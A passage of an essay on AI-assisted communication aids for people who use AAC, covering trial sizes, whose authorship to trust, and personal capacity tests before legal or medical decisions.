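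Such trials cannot show whether a particular person understands the drafts, presses the switch deliberately, or has the energy to reject a sentence that is nearly right. Even if all 50 people in a trial can get their messages across, up to about 6% of similar users might be unable to, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 people, all of them successful, but AAC studies often have fewer than ten participants. A trial with literate adults would also reveal little about children who cannot yet read.

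Williams and Holyfield (2025), in *Future of AAC technologies*, argue that people who use AAC should drive its development, and that development should focus on solutions for those whom current technology helps least. If companies chose trial volunteers this way, they would include people who type very slowly and people whose understanding is uncertain. These people have the most difficulty correcting a wrong draft.

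The burden of proof can then differ from one user to another. A literate adult who uses an aid alone should get the same trust as a speaking person, and anyone who doubts an ordinary message should have a specific reason, such as a detail that contradicts what the user said earlier. When it is unclear whether the user understands the drafts, anyone who wants to act on an expanded sentence should first show that the user understands sentences like it. When a helper is involved, the helper may be the author, as in FC, whatever tests the device has passed. The Transmitter points out that predictive text on a tablet lets spellers, and potentially their facilitators, write complex sentences much faster than they could letter by letter.

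Regular personal tests need not disrupt ordinary life. The man in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* took regular tests, in which his implant decoded more than 99% of words correctly, and still used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. Someone who uses an AI-equipped aid and expects to make a will, give evidence or consent to surgery might choose to take a similar test in advance, with questions the assistant cannot answer. They could then show the result to each new doctor or lawyer instead of taking another test, at least until an update changed the model.
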